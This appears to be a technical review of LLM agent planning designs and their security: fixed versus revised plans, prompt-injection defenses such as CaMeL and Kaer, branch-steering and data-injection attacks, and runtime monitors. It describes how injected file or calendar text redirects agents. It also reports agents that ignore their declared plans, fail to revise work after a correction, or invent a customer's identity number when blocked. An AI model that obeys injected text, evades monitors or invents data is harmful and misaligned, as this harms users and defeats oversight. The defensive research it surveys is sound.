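ZenML's summary includes two failures of this wider kind. In one, 1,000 agents called the same server at once, and response times rose from half a second to 47 seconds. In the other, agents loaded whole sets of documentation for every request, so each request used 45,000 tokens instead of the expected 1,000, and the daily cost was $1,350 instead of $30. A cap on rounds would not have prevented either failure, because both could happen without extra rounds.

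## Experiments with fixed plans and plans that change during the run

A run that decides its own steps is harder to bound, so this flexibility should bring some benefit. Researchers have measured that benefit mostly by counting completed tasks. They have also attacked agents to find out what fixing the plan in advance protects.

### Workflows written for each question

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DynaFlow*, gave a model, the main agent, a scripting tool much like the one in Claude Code. The main agent can answer a question directly, call a tool or write a JavaScript program that runs several subagents. After the program runs, the main agent receives its results and trace, and can then answer or write another program. The researchers trained only the main agent, first on 2,257 examples from a stronger model and then on 712 of those that passed a check of their design.

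The trained agent correctly answered 88.1% of 688 questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge when it had to start with a workflow. The best of the other methods was Self-Refine, in which a model criticizes and revises its own answer, with 77.2%.

Most of that lead comes from web search. The subagents could search and Self-Refine couldn't, which matters most for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several sources. Li and colleagues acknowledge this difference. Converting their percentages into correct answers shows how large it is:

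| Method | HotpotQA (200 questions) | All other questions (488) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, direct answer | 95 | 397 |
| Untrained model with web search | 155 | 359 |
| Untrained model, workflow required | 163 | 359 |
| Five answers and a vote | 101 | 423 |
| Self-Refine | 96 | 435 |
| AFlow, a workflow fixed in advance | 94 | 432 |
| Trained model, direct answer | 103 | 428 |
| Trained model, workflow optional | 169 | 436 |
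| Trained model, workflow required | 167 | 439 |

The trained workflows produced 75 more correct answers than Self-Refine, 71 of them on HotpotQA. An untrained model with web search and no workflow already answers 155 of the HotpotQA questions correctly, so the trained workflows add about a dozen. On the other 488 questions, using a new workflow for each question produced seven more correct answers than AFlow's fixed workflows. AFlow's workflows came from an earlier release, and a fixed workflow designed for these questions might have closed that gap.

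It's hard to say how much of the gain comes from structure rather than extra computation, because Li and colleagues don't report token use or give the simpler methods the same amount of computation. Delegation doesn't help by itself, since the untrained model got 38 fewer answers right outside HotpotQA when it had to use a workflow. Training also raised the number of correct answers the model gave outside HotpotQA without a workflow, from 397 to 428. The remaining gain of 11 correct answers could come from better structure, from the subagents' tools or simply from running about four subagents per question.

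When the workflow was optional, the trained agent skipped it on 47% of the questions. The average number of subagents per question fell from 4.16 to 2.44, and the number of correct answers fell by one. This is probably the most useful result for readers who want to lower their costs.

The experiment doesn't show how much changing a plan helps, because the agent could write a second workflow in both settings. Li and colleagues didn't test an agent that had to keep its first workflow.

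### Tasks that change partway through

*ClawArena-Team* (Xiong, Ji and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing revision, because it changes the task while the agent is working on it. It tested twelve models on 41 scenarios from fields such as law and medicine, with 258 rounds of questions, and added or replaced files before 44 of the rounds. Each model managed the same pool of subagents, which it needed because it could read only text and some of the evidence was in images, audio or video.

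The score is the share of rounds passed multiplied by the average of four measures of management, such as the share of its available files that a subagent used. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 60.0, having passed 74.4% of the rounds with a management average of 80.6%.

Models that ran more workflows didn't reliably score higher. GPT-5.4 scored 49.7 with 13 workflows and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.6 with 112, and the managing model cost about $20 in each case. Higher spending raised scores unevenly. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 46.4 for $1.70, while GPT-5.5 scored 51.0 for $43. All twelve models could change their plans, so the benchmark can't show whether a fixed plan would have done worse.

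Managers repeatedly acknowledged a correction in conversation but never changed the document they had already produced. In the claim letter example, an agent would make the same mistake if it read a revised repair estimate and still sent the old figure. Letting an agent revise its plan helps little if it doesn't also revise the work that depends on that plan.

No model reached 50% on the file measure, so subagents typically had access to about twice as many files as they opened. When a model creates subagents during the run and chooses their permissions, a reviewer should expect those permissions to be too broad and separately set an outer limit on them.

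### Planning before reading

The text an agent reads can contain instructions from someone other than the user, such as a line in a claimant's file telling the model to approve the claim. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*. A *plan-then-execute* agent limits the damage by choosing its steps before it reads any such text.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. The assistant plans two steps, reading the calendar and writing an e-mail to the boss's address. A malicious calendar entry can't add a third step or change the address, because the assistant has already fixed both. The entry can still change the body of the e-mail in any way.

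The CaMeL system (Debenedetti et al., 2025) turns the plan into a program. A *privileged* model receives only the user's request and writes the code, which an ordinary interpreter runs. To get information from a document, the program calls a *quarantined* model, which has no tools and can only return a value. The interpreter can track where each value came from and check the value against a policy before a tool uses it.

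This gives the program *control-flow integrity*, which Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, define to mean that the planner alone decides which functions run, in what order and under what conditions. A reviewer of a task graph wants nearly the same property. The program may have loops and branches, but the documents it reads can't add a new kind of step.

### What planning early costs

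*AgentDojo* is a benchmark of simulated office tasks, such as handling e-mail and bank transfers, with attacks hidden in the data. In tests by *AutoDojo* (2026), a newer benchmark that generates its own attacks, an agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 63.2% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks without protection and 28.1% with CaMeL. But CaMeL cut the success rate of AgentDojo's attacks from 50.4% to 0.3%. Across all five models tested, neither benchmark's attacks succeeded against CaMeL more than 6.4% of the time.

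*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) points out that developers have applied such designs mainly where the tools are few and their effects are known in advance. Foerster and colleagues tried a harder case, an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner can't see the screen, so it has to write a branch for everything that might appear, such as a cookie notice or a login page.

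An average plan for AgentDojo has 52 lines of code and fewer than four branches, while one for computer use has 213 lines and about 40 branches. Roughly half of the plan's nodes are fallbacks that a given run never reaches. Foerster and colleagues list approval before execution as one advantage of a complete plan, but a person would need a long time to review plans of this length.

One test of the plans used *OSWorld*, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop software. It covered the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved while watching the screen. The first fixed plan for each task succeeded in 31 cases, or 28%. With five separate plans for each task, at least one succeeded in 62 cases, or 57%. The higher figure assumes that somebody can tell which of the five plans worked.

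Extra attempts also explain an apparent gain for UI-TARS, a small open model. It solved 24.4% of all the tasks by itself and 29.0% with fixed plans, but the second figure allows three attempts per task. On the first attempt alone, it solved 22.0% of all the tasks with the plans, slightly fewer than without them.

Foerster and colleagues also compared the fixed plan with Fides, a design that calls the planner again before every action. Both designs attempted the same 60 tasks:

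| When the planner works | First attempt | Best of five attempts | Tokens, compared with an unprotected agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, before the run | 41.7% | 65.0% | 1.88 times |
| Before every action | 33.3% | 66.7% | 29.6 times |

Planning again before every action produced no clear improvement and used almost 16 times as many tokens, because the planner reread the whole history each time. But Fides hides the screen's contents from its planner, so this comparison doesn't measure what an agent gains by looking at the screen before it plans. The 109 tasks that Claude had solved are better evidence on that question, and the loss on them was large.

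### How data can choose among approved steps

Suppose the insurer's agent pays claims, and a privileged model has written this plan before opening any files:

```python
files  = list_files(claim)
notes  = [reader("Summarise this file", f) for f in files]
amount = reader("Amount claimed, in euros", files)
payee  = reader("Account to pay", files)

if amount > 10_000:
    ask_person(notes, amount, payee)    # stops the run if the answer is no
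pay(payee, amount)
```

Here `reader` is the quarantined model. No file can make this program delete a record or e-mail a stranger, because the program has no code for either action. The files still determine how many readings take place, whether a person sees the payment, and which account receives it. The program can follow the approved plan exactly and still pay a €9,900 claim to an unfamiliar account without anyone reviewing it.

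A reviewer could find the path around the person by deleting `ask_person` and searching for a route to `pay`. That search wouldn't reveal the problem with the account number, which is an argument rather than a step, so the reviewer also has to trace each value back to its source. The insurer could take the account number from its own customer records, cap the number of files, and ask a person about every payment whose amount came from a document. A CaMeL policy could enforce the account rule by rejecting any number that didn't come from those records.

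Restricting what the quarantined model can return also helps. In another example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, an agent finds this month's invoices and e-mails them to the accounting department. An isolated model reads each file and can answer only yes or no when asked if it is an invoice. The sender of a malicious file can get it included, but could have done the same with a real invoice. In the payment program, `reader` can return any account number, so a malicious file has much more influence.

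Foerster and colleagues use the term *branch steering* for attacks that send a run down a branch the planner wrote for some other purpose. They built two such attacks, both of which mislead the model that looks at the screen. As defenses, they tried comparing that model's answers with the web page's code and asking a second model. An attack could get past either defense, and making the second model more suspicious caused it to reject harmless pages too.

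*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that attacks on an agent's data succeeded 49.1% of the time with no defense, 40.7% against a plan-then-execute design and 23.1% against CaMeL with its policies. The CaMeL rate is much higher than the one in *AutoDojo*, probably because these attacks didn't need to change the plan. A fixed plan protects well against new steps but only weakly against bad values in the steps it already has.

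### Checking the plan again after each repair

Some tasks can't keep their first plan because an obstacle appears only during the run. *Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting dilemma: a policy that allows every possible repair in advance hardly restricts anything, but if the policy is rewritten from what the agents report, a malicious agent could rewrite it.

Kaer doesn't show the planner any text written by the agents. When a step fails, the planner receives only one or more of 13 fixed reasons, such as "information not found". The planner has to build the repair from seven operations, which include rerunning, inserting or removing a step and giving a step to a different agent. Finished steps can't change. Before the run continues, Kaer checks that every step in the revised plan uses only permitted capabilities and sends its output only to permitted agents. A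 cap on the number of repairs prevents endless replanning.

Suppose the agent that reads claim files can't decode a scanned page. It reports a missing capability, and the planner inserts a text-recognition step. If the user has already authorized text recognition for this job, the run continues. Otherwise Kaer prompts the user for approval, which covers only that step and that agent. This is a sensible way to renew approval because the user has to consider only the new permission, not the whole plan.

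None of Kaer's conditions directly concerns the order of steps. If the drafting agent may pass its output straight to the sending agent, a repair could remove the check on the claim letter and still be valid. The insurer could prevent this by sending drafts only to the checking agent, or by repeating the search for a path around the gate after every repair.

Mallick and colleagues tested Kaer on 14 tasks with hidden obstacles, such as a revenue figure that appears only on a company's website. The tests also included 14 goals for an attacker who controls the file-reading agent. They compared Kaer with ControlValve, which fixes its policy before the run, and Magentic-One, which replans freely. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the model, Kaer blocked 92.3% of attacks, ControlValve 69.8% and Magentic-One 35.0%.

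Without an attacker, Kaer completed 64.3% of the tasks with Sol, and ControlValve completed 54.3%. The gap was much wider with GPT-5.6 Terra, at 65.7% against 34.3%. These percentages are consistent with five attempts at each task, which would make Kaer's lead with Sol seven runs out of 70. The results support limited repair over a fixed policy, but Mallick and colleagues designed the tasks to need repair.

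Most of the attacks that succeeded against Kaer used an agent's ordinary output, which Kaer passes on without checking it. When the researchers also had a model check each output, the share of blocked attacks rose from about 87% to 96.8%. Kaer also doesn't inspect the arguments of permitted tool calls, so a wrong account number would get through.

### Rules that apply to every action

A runtime monitor doesn't need the whole plan, because it checks each action just before it happens. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies of specifying, checking and enforcing safe behavior in agents. They consider runtime monitors the most mature way to enforce rules. One such monitor, AgentSpec, prevented more than 90% of programming agents' unsafe executions and evaluated each rule in milliseconds.

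Agent-C enforces rules about the order of actions, such as requiring a customer to log in before the agent opens their data. If the model is about to produce a call that breaks a rule, Agent-C steers it toward one that complies. With GPT-5, the share of behavior that followed the rules rose from 83.7% to 100%, and task success rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. ProbGuard learns from past traces to predict trouble. In tests with simulated household agents, it reduced unsafe behavior by 65%, and the agents still completed 80.4% of their tasks.

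In a study of customer-service tasks, a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked an action, the agents often tried another unsafe one, such as inventing a customer's identity number. The study used only two open models, and Dantas and colleagues give its evidence their lowest rating. Agent-C may have avoided this problem because it gives the model an allowed action instead of only refusing the forbidden one.

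A monitor also can't check steps that the agent hasn't chosen yet. Suppose the agent pays half of a claim and then finds that the other half needs approval, which a person refuses to give. The monitor can correctly stop the second payment, but the first has already left the account. A reviewer who saw the complete plan could have moved the approval before both payments.

### Guarantees for plans that don't exist yet

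Dantas and colleagues surveyed 38 studies and found none that offers sound guarantees before execution when the plan is assembled during the run. The static tools in the survey, including AgentProof by Xavier and colleagues, need a finite graph that exists before the run starts.

The finding applies only to the studies in the survey. The main search ended in May 2026, before Kaer appeared, and a repeat search found 11 relevant studies that the survey had left out. Kaer does check every revised plan before running it, but only for permissions and where outputs may go.

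One proposal in the survey is to check the graph as it grows. Each time the agent adds a step, the system would add a node to a record of the graph and repeat the relevant tests. For the claim letter, it could search from the run's current position for any path that sends the letter without approval. Each search would take little computation, but it would find a violation only after the agent had added the step that caused it.

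The other proposal is to prove a property of a template once, then check that each new plan is a valid copy of it. For example, an insurer might approve a template that reads any number of files, drafts a letter, checks it, asks a person to approve it and sends it. A model could fill in the files and the language, and the proof that a person approves the letter before it is sent would still hold for the copy.

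This works only if the template limits what can go in each blank, and Airflow's mapped shell command doesn't do that. Dantas and colleagues present both proposals as directions for research, so there are no results yet.

### People who approve a plan

A person's approval of a plan means little if the agent doesn't follow it. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) measured how often agents followed their plans on household tasks, websites and software repairs. The agents stated a plan and then chose their actions one at a time. Only about 22% to 45% of runs kept the structure of the stated plan, and for plans with several levels the share was typically below 25%. In one run, the agent skipped two parts of its plan and went on to later ones. Programs designed to execute a particular kind of plan kept to its structure much better.

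Someone who approves such a plan in a chat window is therefore approving a statement of intent. The approval limits the run only if the runtime enforces the plan, as CaMeL's interpreter does.

There seem to be no experiments in which people approve a plan and later judge the agent's revisions. The closest study in Dantas and colleagues' survey had only 12 participants, who made better plans and were more satisfied when a model checker helped them. It doesn't show whether people notice a harmful change to a plan they have already approved. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, and an agent that replans often will ask for approval often. A useful experiment would hide a harmful change in the fifth revision and count how many people caught it.

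Benchmarks also leave out things an insurer would need to know. Each task comes with a test of whether the agent succeeded, but in practice a wrong letter to a claimant may go unnoticed for months. Scores usually count every failure equally, so a missing revenue figure counts as much as a payment to the wrong account.

Attack results are especially hard to apply to real use. A system that blocks 92% of attacks in a test may block a smaller share in real use, because an attacker who finds one that works can reuse it with every claim.
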